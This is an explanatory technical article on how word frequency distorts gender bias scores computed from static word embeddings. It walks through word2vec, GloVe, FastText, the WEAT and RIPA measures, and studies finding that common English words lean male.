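# How Word Frequency Distorts Gender Bias Measured in Static Word Embeddings

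## How gender bias is measured from word vectors

A word embedding gives every word in a vocabulary a vector, which is a list of usually a few hundred numbers. A program computes these numbers from the words that occur near each word in a large body of text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Researchers therefore take the closeness of two vectors as a sign of how strongly the text associates the two words. Many have used this to measure gender bias. If the vector for "nurse" is closer to those for "she" and "woman" than to those for "he" and "man", they conclude that the text links nursing with women. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2022) defines bias in this sense as how much the language about different groups differs.

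This measurement is flawed because a word's vector, and therefore any gender score computed from it, depends on how often the word occurs as well as on the words that appear near it. A common word can score as male, or a rare one as female, for reasons unrelated to how the text portrays men and women. Frequency affects the score at several points, both in training the vectors and in choosing the words to compare.

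### Describing a text or repairing a system

People measure bias in word vectors for two purposes. A social scientist wants to describe a corpus, the body of text behind the vectors, and might ask whether novels from 1900 associated women with the home more closely than recent novels do. An engineer wants to keep prejudice out of a product that uses the vectors, such as a program that sorts job applications. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) distinguish these purposes in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, and frequency matters differently for each. If frequency has shifted the vector for "pilot" towards the male terms, the engineer has a real problem whatever the cause, because the sorting program uses that vector, while the social scientist would draw a false conclusion about the novels. Research on word frequency is mostly about such false conclusions.

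Static embeddings give each word one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Newer language models compute a new vector for a word in each context and do better on most language tasks, but social scientists have kept using static embeddings. Plisiecki (2026) points out in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* that having one vector per word lets a researcher average a list of words into a concept, measure along a line between two concepts, and check the result by looking at the nearest words. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) also treats it as an advantage that static vectors form a fixed coordinate system open to direct inspection. One drawback is that a static vector averages the different senses of a word such as "bank". Plisiecki also says a scientific instrument should be robust to word frequency, which static embeddings are not by default.

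Static embeddings are also quick to train. A desktop computer can train one on the whole English Wikipedia in hours, so a historian can train a separate one for each period. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) is a recent study that relies on historical embeddings. Researchers can also download vectors instead of training them. Carlson, Bauer and Manning released a new English set in *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025) because the widely used 2014 vectors had no entry for words such as "covid".

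### Windows and word counts

Training starts from co-occurrence. Two words co-occur when one is within a fixed number of words of the other, a span called the window. With a window of two words on each side, "said" in "the nurse said she was tired" co-occurs with "the", "nurse", "she" and "was". In practice, windows are wider, often ten words on each side.

Valentini and colleagues used the English Wikipedia of April 2021. After they removed articles of fewer than 50 words, about 1.7 billion words in 78 million sentences remained. They then dropped every word that occurred fewer than 100 times, which left 222,144 distinct words. More than half of these, 116,340, occurred between 100 and about 316 times. Only 117 words, excluding the gender terms, occurred more than a million times. Each of these is thus at least three thousand times as common as a typical word in the vocabulary. Word frequencies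 are similarly uneven in other large texts, and every training method has to handle this in some way.

### Word2vec and negative sampling

Word2vec is a family of training programs from Google. Most studies of gender scores use its skip-gram version with negative sampling (SGNS). *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced SGNS, which gives each word $w$ two vectors, $v_w$ for when it is the centre of a window and $v'_w$ for when it is a neighbour of the centre word.

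The original skip-gram aim was to predict the neighbours of each centre word. An exact prediction needs a sum over the whole vocabulary at every step, which may mean millions of terms. Negative sampling substitutes an easier task, telling real neighbours from random words. For a centre word $w$ and a real neighbour $c$, training increases the quantity

$$\log \sigma(v'_c \cdot v_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_{n_i \sim P_n}\left[\log \sigma(-v'_{n_i} \cdot v_w)\right]$$

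The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term grows as the vectors of the real pair line up, and the second grows as $v_w$ turns away from the vectors of $k$ noise words, which the program draws at random from a distribution $P_n$. Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 noise words for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones. Each training step shifts the vectors slightly. Words with the same neighbours shift in much the same way, so their vectors end up close together.

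Frequency comes in first through subsampling. Very common words reveal little about their neighbours, since almost everything occurs near "the". Before training on an occurrence of a word, the program may therefore discard it, with probability

$$1 - \sqrt{t/f}$$

where $f$ is the word's share of the corpus and $t$ is a threshold, typically around $10^{-5}$. Words rarer than the threshold always stay. In the Wikipedia corpus "he" makes up about 0.7% of all words and "she" about 0.2%. The formula discards some 96% of the occurrences of "he" and 93% of those of "she", which reduces the ratio between them from 3.4 to about 1.8. A different form of the rule appears in *Improving Word Representations* (2019): the program keeps an occurrence with probability $(\sqrt{f/t}+1)\,t/f$, and $t$ lies between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. At the upper end of that range it would keep every "she" and about half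 of the occurrences of "he". Applied studies usually leave this setting at its default, though it changes how unequal the two pronouns are when training begins.

The other deliberate adjustment is to the noise distribution, where a word's chance of serving as noise is proportional to its count raised to the power 0.75. Mikolov and colleagues also tried raw counts and equal chances for all words, but the power of 0.75 did better than either on every task. It reduces the differences in frequency, so a word 10,000 times as common as another is drawn as noise only 1,000 times as often, and "he" is drawn about 2.5 times as often as "she". Real neighbours still appear in proportion to the subsampled counts, so the pull towards a word and the push away from it grow at different rates as the word becomes more common.

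Frequent words also get more training. A word that occurs 100 times is the centre word 100 times in each pass over the corpus, whereas "he" is the centre word more than 400,000 times, even after subsampling at $10^{-5}$.

### GloVe

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, produced similar vectors by first counting how often words occur near each other and then fitting vectors to those counts. Their program goes through the corpus once and records $X_{ij}$, the number of times word $j$ occurs in the window around word $i$. A pair $d$ words apart adds $1/d$ to the count, because they expected distant neighbours to carry less information.

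Their starting observation was that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities reflect meaning. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam". For "gas" the ratio was 0.085, and for "water", which goes with both, it was 1.36. To turn such ratios into differences between vectors, the dot product of two words' vectors should equal the logarithm of a co-occurrence probability:

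$$w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j = \log X_{ij} - \log X_i$$

As in word2vec, each word has one vector $w$ and another, $\tilde{w}$, for its role as context. $X_i$ is the total of all counts for word $i$, so the last term is in effect a measure of how common the word is. It does not depend on $j$. Pennington and colleagues therefore replaced it with an adjustable constant for each word, the bias term $b_i$ (a technical name, with no connection to prejudice), and added a matching constant $\tilde{b}_j$ for the context word. Training then minimises

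$$J = \sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i \cdot \tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j - \log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

The constants can absorb word frequency and leave only association in the vectors, but the objective doesn't guarantee this. It only requires the dot product and the two constants to add up to the right total, so the vectors can carry some of the frequency themselves. A gender score uses only the vectors, so any frequency information in them can affect it. On its GloVe web page, the Stanford NLP Group mentions visible trends by word frequency in the finished vectors and considers a linguistic origin unlikely.

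Word frequency also affects the vectors through the weighting function $f$, which equals $(x/100)^{3/4}$ for co-occurrence counts below 100 and 1 for anything higher. A pair that co-occurs once has a weight of about 0.03, and a pair that co-occurs ten times has a weight of 0.18. Pairs that never co-occur have a weight of zero, so training ignores them. According to Pennington and colleagues, these make up 75% to 95% of all possible pairs. A rare target word and a rare gender term such as "hers" will often never co-occur, and their similarity then depends entirely on their co-occurrences with other words. The final vector for a word is usually the sum of $w$ and $\tilde{w}$.

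### FastText and the minimum count

FastText keeps the negative-sampling objective and changes what a word vector is made of. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, mark the beginning and end of each word and cut it into every sequence of three to six characters. Each sequence has its own vector $z_g$, the complete word counts as one more sequence, and the word's vector is the sum. Its match with a context word $c$ is

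$$s(w,c) = \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}_w} z_g \cdot v_c$$

where $\mathcal{G}_w$ is the set of sequences in $w$. The boundary marks keep the "her" inside "where" separate from the pronoun "her". In the later version of *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017), a word has a vector of its own plus the average of its sequence vectors, which gives the whole word more say.

A rare word thus takes much of its vector from sequences that more common words also contain. Bojanowski and colleagues intended this, because it yields usable vectors for words that occur only a few times. The sharing also affects gender terms, because some of them overlap in spelling. "He", "she" and "the" all end in the sequence "he" plus the end mark, so every "the" that survives subsampling helps train a part of the vectors for both pronouns. "Male" and "female" have six sequences in common, more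 than half of those in "male" and about a third of those in "female". "Man" and "woman" have three in common.

Bojanowski and colleagues also drew noise words in proportion to the square root of their frequency, an exponent of 0.5. This distribution is flatter than word2vec's, and "he" is drawn about 1.8 times as often as "she". Other software may use a different exponent. Valentini and colleagues, for example, trained FastText with Gensim, a common Python library, and tried exponents of 0.75 and 1 when testing different settings.

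All these methods leave out the rarest words, but their cut-offs vary. Mikolov and colleagues and Bojanowski and colleagues required at least five occurrences. Pennington and colleagues kept the 400,000 most frequent words of most of their corpora. Carlson and colleagues chose a minimum of 20 occurrences for their Wikipedia and newswire vectors because the trained vectors then agreed best with the statistically optimal solution for the same counts. This left about 1.29 million words. The cut-off determines which words can have a gender score. If a program deletes rare words before it forms the pairs, as in both Valentini studies, the cut-off also affects the windows, because the remaining words move closer together and a ten-word window covers more of the original text.

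### From vectors to a gender score

The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for a vector's length. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Dividing by the lengths removes any effect of frequency on the vectors' lengths, but frequency also affects their directions. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, caution more generally that cosine measures association reliably only if the vectors are spread about equally in all directions. In the GloVe vectors they examined, randomly chosen pairs had an average cosine of 0.19, whereas an even spread would give roughly zero.

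A word's gender score is its average cosine with a list $A$ of female terms minus its average cosine with a list $B$ of male terms:

$$s(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

A positive score means the word leans female, and a negative score means it leans male. In an invented two-dimensional example, "nurse" is (3, 4), "she" is (0, 1), "woman" is (5, 12), "he" is (1, 0) and "man" is (12, 5). The dot product of "nurse" and "she" is 4 and their lengths are 5 and 1, so their cosine is 0.80. The same steps give 0.97 for "woman", 0.60 for "he" and 0.86 for "man". The female average is 0.885 and the male average is 0.731, so "nurse" scores +0.15.

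Social scientists often want to compare groups of words. The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, does this on the model of a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words under time pressure and faster sorting indicates a closer mental link. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, put cosine similarity in the place of reaction time. They take two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and compute

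$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y} s(w)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The lists $A$ and $B$ can hold any pair of opposites. With pleasant and unpleasant words, flowers against insects gave an effect of 1.50 in GloVe vectors, compared with 1.35 in the original experiment on people. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because an embedding has no individual test subjects whose answers could vary. Word frequency was already a practical nuisance in this first study. Some African American names on the psychologists' lists were too rare in the corpus, so the researchers deleted them, along with an equal number of European American names picked at random.

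To compute the WEAT's p-value, the target words in $X$ and $Y$ are pooled and divided into two equal sets in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these divisions in which the difference between the sets' summed scores exceeds the observed one. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 divisions. Readers of published results have to check the order of the word lists, because it determines the sign of the result. The usual tests of mathematics and science against the arts put the male terms first, so a positive result means that mathematics or science leans male.

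For single words there is the SC-WEAT, short for single-category WEAT. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, who used it to show that the most common English words mostly lean male, define it as

$$ES(w) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{std}_{x \in A \cup B} \cos(w,x)}$$

SC-WEAT divides a word's gender score by the standard deviation of that word's cosines with all the gender terms. In the invented example, the four cosines have a standard deviation of 0.134, so "nurse" has an SC-WEAT of 1.15. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the score's sign, so the count of male-leaning words is the same with either measure, but the ranking of words may well differ.

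### Effect sizes that do not compare

The term "effect size" refers to several calculations. The WEAT divides the difference in scores between two groups of target words by the spread of scores across those words. The SC-WEAT divides one word's score by the spread of that word's cosines. Valentini and colleagues sort the vocabulary into frequency bins, groups of words that occur about equally often, and divide each bin's average gender score by the standard deviation of its scores. Researchers interpret all of these using the same conventional thresholds of 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one.

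WEAT and the average score of a frequency bin can give very different results for the same words. In an invented example, "nurse" scores +0.15, "teacher" +0.05, "pilot" −0.05 and "engineer" −0.15. A WEAT comparing the first two words with the last two gives 1.79, close to the maximum of 2.0. If the four words form one frequency bin, their average is zero, so the bin shows no effect. If every score were a tenth as large, the WEAT would still be 1.79. A large WEAT result therefore shows that the groups separate cleanly relative to the spread of their scores, but the differences in cosine may be very small.

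### The gender terms and their frequencies

Caliskan and colleagues and Valentini and colleagues use the same eight female and eight male terms, which go back to the early WEAT work. The lists treat gender as binary, as nearly all of this research does. Some studies use only "she" and "he". Valentini and colleagues counted all sixteen terms in the April 2021 Wikipedia:

| Female term | Occurrences | Male term | Occurrences |
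|---|---:|---|---:|
| she | 3,517,570 | he | 11,815,189 |
| her | 3,720,408 | him | 1,811,552 |
| hers | 5,706 | his | 9,603,118 |
| woman | 236,954 | man | 443,881 |
| girl | 141,616 | boy | 124,326 |
| daughter | 294,043 | son | 541,828 |
| sister | 179,511 | brother | 287,544 |
| female | 282,159 | male | 181,471 |

In total, the male terms occur about three times as often as the female ones (24.8 million times against 8.4 million), and most of the difference comes from the pronouns. Some female nouns and adjectives are more common than their male counterparts, such as "female", which occurs about one and a half times as often as "male", and "girl", which occurs slightly more often than "boy". The pronouns also don't match one to one, because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", while "hers" is rare.

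The gender score gives each term in a list equal weight, so "hers", with fewer than 6,000 occurrences, counts for as much as "she", with 3.5 million. An average on a logarithmic scale keeps that equal weighting, and it gives about 280,000 occurrences for a typical female term and about 870,000 for a typical male term, again a ratio of roughly three to one. Valentini and colleagues regard this imbalance as a form of bias in its own right, which researchers can measure by counting words. The gender score is meant to capture the contexts in which women and men appear in a text, so the counts should not affect it.

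## A proof that the standard test needs equally frequent gender terms

The frequencies of the gender terms affect the score even in an idealised setting without noise. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved this for a WEAT with one female and one male term. If the corpus treats a target word as neutral between the two terms, the word gets a gender score of zero only if the terms are equally frequent (Proposition 1). The error arises because the cosine divides by the lengths of the gender terms' vectors, which depend on frequency.

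### From a neutral word to a non-zero score

The proof starts from a result that Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg published in 2014. SGNS never builds a table of word associations, but its vectors approximate one. Each entry in the table is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a word and a context word, minus a constant:

$$w \cdot x_c = \mathrm{PMI}(w,x) - \log k, \qquad \mathrm{PMI}(w,x) = \log \frac{p(w,x)}{p(w)\,p(x)}$$

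Here $w$ is the target's word vector, $x_c$ is the context vector of the gender term $x$, and $k$ is the number of noise words. PMI is zero if two words co-occur exactly as often as they would by chance, and positive if they co-occur more often. Perfect reconstruction means the equation holds exactly for every pair of words.

Let $x$ be "she" and $y$ be "he". Ethayarajh and colleagues call a target word unbiased if its table entries for the two terms are equal. This amounts to $p(w|x) = p(w|y)$, so the word makes up the same share of the text around "she" as of the text around "he". It may still occur more times near "he" than near "she" because "he" is more frequent.

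Equal entries mean equal inner products with the two context vectors, $w \cdot x_c = w \cdot y_c$. The gender score uses word vectors, however, so the proof needs a second assumption, that every context vector is the word vector multiplied by the same positive number $\lambda$. Then $w \cdot x = w \cdot y$ as well. With $m$ for this shared value, the gender score becomes

$$s(w) = \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert \lVert x \rVert} - \frac{w \cdot y}{\lVert w \rVert \lVert y \rVert} = \frac{m}{\lVert w \rVert}\left(\frac{1}{\lVert x \rVert} - \frac{1}{\lVert y \rVert}\right)$$

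Unless $m$ is zero, the score is zero only if the two gender terms have vectors of equal length. The last assumption links length to frequency:

$$\lVert x \rVert^2 = \alpha_1 \log p(x) + \alpha_2$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are constants. If $\alpha_1$ is not zero, equal lengths require $p(x) = p(y)$, which completes the proof. The published proposition overlooks the case $m = 0$, in which the target is at right angles to both terms and scores zero whatever their frequencies. This is a narrow exception, since the PMI would have to equal $\log k$ exactly. Ethayarajh and colleagues extend the result to GloVe.

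### An illustration with "he" and "she"

The following example uses word frequencies from the Wikipedia corpus, but all its other numbers are made up. The squared length of a gender term's vector is $10 + \ln p$, the target's vector has length 2, and the target's inner product with each gender term is +1.

| Term | Share of corpus | $\ln p$ | Squared length | Length | Cosine with target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
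| she | 0.207% | −6.18 | 3.82 | 1.95 | 0.256 |
| he | 0.695% | −4.97 | 5.03 | 2.24 | 0.223 |

The neutral word scores about +0.03, which is slightly female. If both inner products are −1, the cosines change sign and the score is about −0.03. The same two gender terms can therefore make some neutral words score as female and others as male, depending on the sign of the inner products.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Proposition 1 supports a weaker claim, because the error can also hide a real association or reverse it. Suppose the target's inner product is −0.9 with "she" and −1 with "he", so it leans female. Its cosines are then −0.230 with "she" and −0.223 with "he", and its score is −0.01, which is slightly male.

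A full WEAT compares two sets of target words, which removes the error only if the error is the same for both sets. The error is proportional to $m/\lVert w \rVert$, so it differs if one set is closer than the other to both gender terms. In the illustration, a neutral word whose inner product with each gender term is +1 would score +0.03, and one whose inner products are −1 would score −0.03. A WEAT comparing these two neutral words gives an effect size of 2, the maximum.

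Proposition 2 generalises this last result. With one word in each of the four sets, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference in cosines, because the standard deviation of two scores is half the difference between them. Ethayarajh and colleagues could therefore make "door" significantly more male than "curtain" by using the terms "masculine" and "feminine", and significantly more female by using "man" and "woman".

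### How well the assumptions hold

Perfect reconstruction is impossible in practice because vectors with few dimensions can only approximate a table that has a row and a column for every word (*Analogies Explained*, 2019). *RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) reported an average error of 17% when fitting vectors directly to PMI values. For SGNS vectors, *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) found errors centred near zero across randomly chosen word pairs, with less spread for more frequent pairs. Such errors would scatter the scores of neutral words around the value in the proof without removing the effect.

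The noise words cause a more systematic departure. Levy and Goldberg's equation applies when the program draws them in proportion to their frequency, but word2vec raises the counts to the power 0.75. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, give the ideal solution for word2vec's rule, in which the inner product is the logarithm of how often the context word occurs as a real neighbour relative to how often it serves as noise. For a neutral word, "he" is 3.4 times as common as "she" among the real neighbours but only 2.5 times as common in the noise, so the inner product with "he" is higher by about 0.3. Subsampling at a threshold of $10^{-5}$ cuts the ratio among real neighbours to 1.8, which makes the inner product with "he" lower by about 0.3. If context vectors equal word vectors, the illustrated score of +0.03 becomes −0.03 without subsampling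 and +0.10 with it. The proof's first step, that the two inner products are equal, therefore fails at word2vec's usual settings, and which one is higher depends on the subsampling threshold.

The assumption that context vectors are word vectors multiplied by a positive number conflicts with measurements. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that SGNS word vectors lie in a narrow cone and that the context vectors point the opposite way. A word that co-occurs with "she" and "he" at the chance rate has a PMI of zero with both, so with five noise words its inner product with their context vectors is $-\log 5$, or about −1.6. Under the assumption, its inner products with their word vectors would be negative too. But word vectors in a narrow cone mostly have positive inner products with each other, so for such a word the assumption and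 the measured geometry give the error opposite signs. In a later revision of the 2018 paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues stated the assumption explicitly and described it as an idealisation that can help explain the vectors without holding exactly.

Ethayarajh and colleagues cite both Arora and colleagues and their own 2018 paper for the link between vector length and word frequency, but the two sources disagree about its direction. Arora and colleagues modeled text as generated by a slowly changing topic that determines which words are likely, and derived that squared length rises with log frequency. They found a correlation of 0.75 between the two across 68,430 Wikipedia words, but used vectors from their own training method, whose objective includes squared lengths. They did not report the same test for SGNS or GloVe.

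In the revised version of the 2018 paper, squared length falls as frequency rises:

$$\lambda \lVert x \rVert^2 = \log \rho - \log p(x) - \log k$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that a word appears in its own context window, which the derivation assumes is the same for all words. A rare word then co-occurs with itself far more often than expected by chance, so it has a high PMI with itself and a long vector. In the model of Arora and colleagues, however, a word's PMI with itself rises with its frequency. Proposition 1 holds in both cases, but the error has the opposite sign. If the squared length in the illustration is $-1 - \ln p$ instead of $10 + \ln p$, the neutral word scores −0.03 instead of +0.03.

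Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, found that the length of skip-gram vectors rises with frequency among rare words and falls among common ones. Oyama and colleagues found that the squared length of such vectors follows the distinctiveness of a word's contexts more closely than its frequency. Equal frequency is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two gender terms to have vectors of equal length. The cosine requires equal lengths, which a researcher can check directly in the trained vectors.

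The proposition is thus better evidence that an error exists than of its size or direction, which have to be measured in experiments on trained vectors.

### Whether gender pairs are equally frequent

Ethayarajh and colleagues thought the problem often goes unnoticed with gender because gender terms come in pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl", that are about equally frequent in most corpora. They expected more trouble with vaguer opposites, such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

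The Wikipedia counts from Valentini and colleagues support this for "boy" and "girl" but not for "man" and "woman", since "man" is 1.9 times as common. The pronouns differ even more, and Ethayarajh and colleagues included "she" with "he" and "her" with "his" among the ten pairs in their own experiments.

A modest frequency ratio does not guarantee a small error either. With the invented numbers from the illustration, "woman" and "man" would give a neutral word a score of +0.09, about three times the error for "she" and "he". The vectors for "woman" and "man" are shorter, so the same difference in squared length changes the cosine more. The exact figure means little, because the invented formula gives negative squared lengths for words with fewer than about 77,000 occurrences. But the effect of a given frequency ratio does depend on how long the vectors are.

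### An inner product instead of a cosine

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed replacing the WEAT with the relational inner product association, or RIPA. It measures how far a word's vector extends along a gender direction. For a single pair of terms,

$$\mathrm{RIPA}(w) = w \cdot b, \qquad b = \frac{x - y}{\lVert x - y \rVert}$$

With several pairs of gender terms, $b$ is the first principal component of their difference vectors. If $x$ is the female term, a positive value indicates a female association. RIPA divides by the length of the difference between the gender terms, but not by the length of either term or of the target. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept those lengths partly because they consider vector length informative.

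Under the assumptions of Proposition 1, RIPA has a simple reading in terms of the corpus:

$$\mathrm{RIPA}(w) = c_{xy} \log \frac{p(w|x)}{p(w|y)}, \qquad c_{xy} = \frac{1/\sqrt{\lambda}}{\sqrt{\alpha - \mathrm{PMI}(x,y) - \log p(x,y)}}$$

The factor $c_{xy}$, which includes another model constant, $\alpha$, depends on the gender pair but not on the target. If "nurse" makes up 0.02% of the words near "she" and 0.01% of those near "he", the logarithm is 0.69, whether "he" is three times or thirty times as common as "she". A neutral word scores zero, which the cosine does not guarantee.

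This interpretation is less certain for GloVe, because it requires the adjustable constants $b_i$ to equal the logarithms of the word counts. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite a conjecture that this is roughly true. If the constants accounted for only 90% of the difference in log count between "he" and "she", the remaining 0.12 would shift every word towards male.

Because the formula gives the value that RIPA would have under perfect reconstruction, Ethayarajh and colleagues could compare the gender association in a corpus with the one in its vectors. They trained SGNS on Wikipedia, averaged each word's RIPA over the ten gender pairs, and compared three groups of words. These are the average sizes of the associations, ignoring their direction:

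| Group | Words | In the corpus | In the vectors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped, such as "nurse" | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Randomly chosen, presumed neutral | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

SGNS amplified gender in the first two groups and left the third practically unchanged. Individual words could move in either direction. On a scale where positive scores lean female, "nurse" rose from +0.19 in the corpus to +1.05 in the vectors, while "doctor" fell from +0.14 to +0.06 and "architect" from +0.06 to −0.16. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to indirect similarity. Two words that seldom occur near each other can still have similar vectors because they share many neighbours.

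The corpus figures depend on two constants that Ethayarajh and colleagues had to estimate, $\lambda$ as 1 and $\alpha$ as −1. An error in $\lambda$ would rescale the figures for all three groups equally, so it alone could not explain why two roughly doubled while the third stayed the same. Differences in vector length between the groups are harder to rule out as an explanation.

### Whether RIPA escapes word frequency

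RIPA equals the target's length times the cosine of its angle with the gender direction, so it lies between $-\lVert w \rVert$ and $\lVert w \rVert$. With perfect reconstruction, this dependence on length is harmless because the formula depends only on the two conditional probabilities. In real vectors, length can make RIPA depend on the target's own frequency. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, gave artificial words the same contexts but different frequencies, and the more frequent ones got longer vectors. They used CBOW, the other version of word2vec, which predicts a word from its neighbours. The formula gives such words the same RIPA, but in practice the more frequent ones would have larger values unless a change in direction compensated.

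A longer vector cannot change the sign of a word's RIPA, but it can change the word's rank among other words. For the amplification result, Ethayarajh and colleagues drew the neutral words only from those that occur at least 10,000 times, and they mention no such minimum for the other groups. If the groups differ in frequency, part of the contrast between them may come from vector length. Comparing words within narrow frequency bands would separate the effect of vector length from amplification.

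The frequency of the gender terms can also affect RIPA through the noise distribution. The difference of 0.3 between a neutral word's inner products with "he" and "she" carries over to RIPA and shifts every target in the same direction, towards male without subsampling and towards female with subsampling at $10^{-5}$. RIPA therefore avoids the unequal division in Proposition 1 but still depends on frequency.

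RIPA also depends on the choice of gender pair more than Ethayarajh and colleagues expected. They argued that replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would hardly matter, provided the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) tested this on 320 professions with ten pairs. Agreement across the pairs on whether a profession leaned male or female was 0.42 for RIPA, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and only about a quarter of professions leaned the same way with every pair. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) notes that pairing is a constraint, and the usual lists of gender terms don't divide neatly into pairs. That study computed RIPA for all combinations of female and male terms and reported the minimum, median and maximum.

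The WEAT remained the usual choice. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used it or its sentence-level version. They listed sensitivity to word frequency among its known problems and thought RIPA had a stronger theoretical basis, but chose the WEAT for their experiments because it was the most widely used.

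## The finding that most common English words lean male

In 2022, Caliskan and colleagues applied the SC-WEAT, the single-word version of the cosine test, to the most common words in two widely used sets of word vectors. They found that most of these words leaned male, and that the male-leaning share was highest among the most common ones. They concluded that everyday English has a "masculine default". The same pattern would also appear if the score itself shifted with word frequency.

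### Counting words on each side

Both sets of vectors come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The GloVe vectors were trained on 840 billion tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks) collected up to 2014 and cover 2.2 million entries. The FastText vectors were trained on 600 billion tokens from May 2017 and cover 2 million. Caliskan and colleagues did not have the original corpora, so they could not count word frequencies, but both vocabularies are ordered from most to least frequent. They computed the SC-WEAT for the 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 most frequent entries, using the usual eight female and eight male terms.

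Each of these groups contains the smaller ones. The table therefore also gives the male-leaning share among only the words that each step adds, which follows from the published counts by subtraction:

| Most frequent words | GloVe: lean male | GloVe: share of added words | FastText: lean male | FastText: share of added words |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 93 (93%) | 93% | 83 (83%) | 83% |
| 1,000 | 774 (77%) | 76% | 651 (65%) | 63% |
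| 10,000 | 6,497 (65%) | 64% | 5,764 (58%) | 57% |
| 100,000 | 54,967 (55%) | 54% | 56,603 (57%) | 56% |

In GloVe, the male-leaning majority shrinks with each step toward rarer words and nearly disappears among the rarest. FastText has a modest male-leaning majority at all frequencies, which is clearly larger only among the thousand most common words.

Many of these words lean only slightly, so Caliskan and colleagues repeated the count with minimum effect sizes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. These are the GloVe results, with the number of male-leaning words first and female-leaning words second:

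| Most frequent words | Above 0.2 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.8 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 75 / 2 | 15 / 1 | 6 / 1 |
| 1,000 | 578 / 117 | 178 / 37 | 49 / 17 |
| 10,000 | 5,008 / 2,343 | 2,686 / 1,229 | 1,187 / 611 |
| 100,000 | 43,568 / 34,170 | 27,272 / 20,671 | 14,369 / 11,373 |

Male-leaning words are in the majority at every threshold, and the same is true in FastText. Among its 1,000 most common words, for example, they lead by 411 to 182 above 0.2 and by 39 to 27 above 0.8. (The published FastText table gives a male share of 66% for large effects in the top 100,000, but its own counts, 15,398 and 12,178, make 56%.)

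Only 7% of the top 1,000 GloVe words have a large effect size (above 0.8 in either direction), compared with 26% of the top 100,000. Nearly all of the most common words therefore lean male by a small or medium amount, while rarer words spread widely in both directions. This pattern could come from a small error that affects all common words alike, or from common words actually appearing slightly more often in men's contexts.

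The size of the majority is not conclusive either, because the 100 words' scores are not independent. They all depend on the same sixteen gender terms, so an error in those sixteen vectors can shift many scores in the same direction at once. Getting 93 heads in 100 coin tosses would be overwhelming evidence of a biased coin only because each toss is independent.

### The case for a masculine default

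Caliskan and colleagues took the term "masculine default" from the psychologists Sapna Cheryan and Hazel Rose Markus. In their view, text on the internet consists mainly of content and contexts related to men, so the words that writers need for almost any subject end up closer to the male terms. The tilt toward male terms supports this view because it appears with two training methods, in web pages from different years and at every effect-size threshold, and is strongest in the words that writers can least avoid.

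They also explain why such a default would matter. In psychological experiments, people judged a name to be more famous if they had seen it before, and people tend to like things more after repeated exposure. Caliskan and colleagues infer that the group people read about more often comes to seem the norm, and that software built on the vectors may favour it too. This argument is about the consequences of a default and is not independent evidence that the gender scores are right. Because the experiments were about how often people encounter something, the argument applies if readers see "he" three times as often as "she", whether or not a word such as "the" has a male score.

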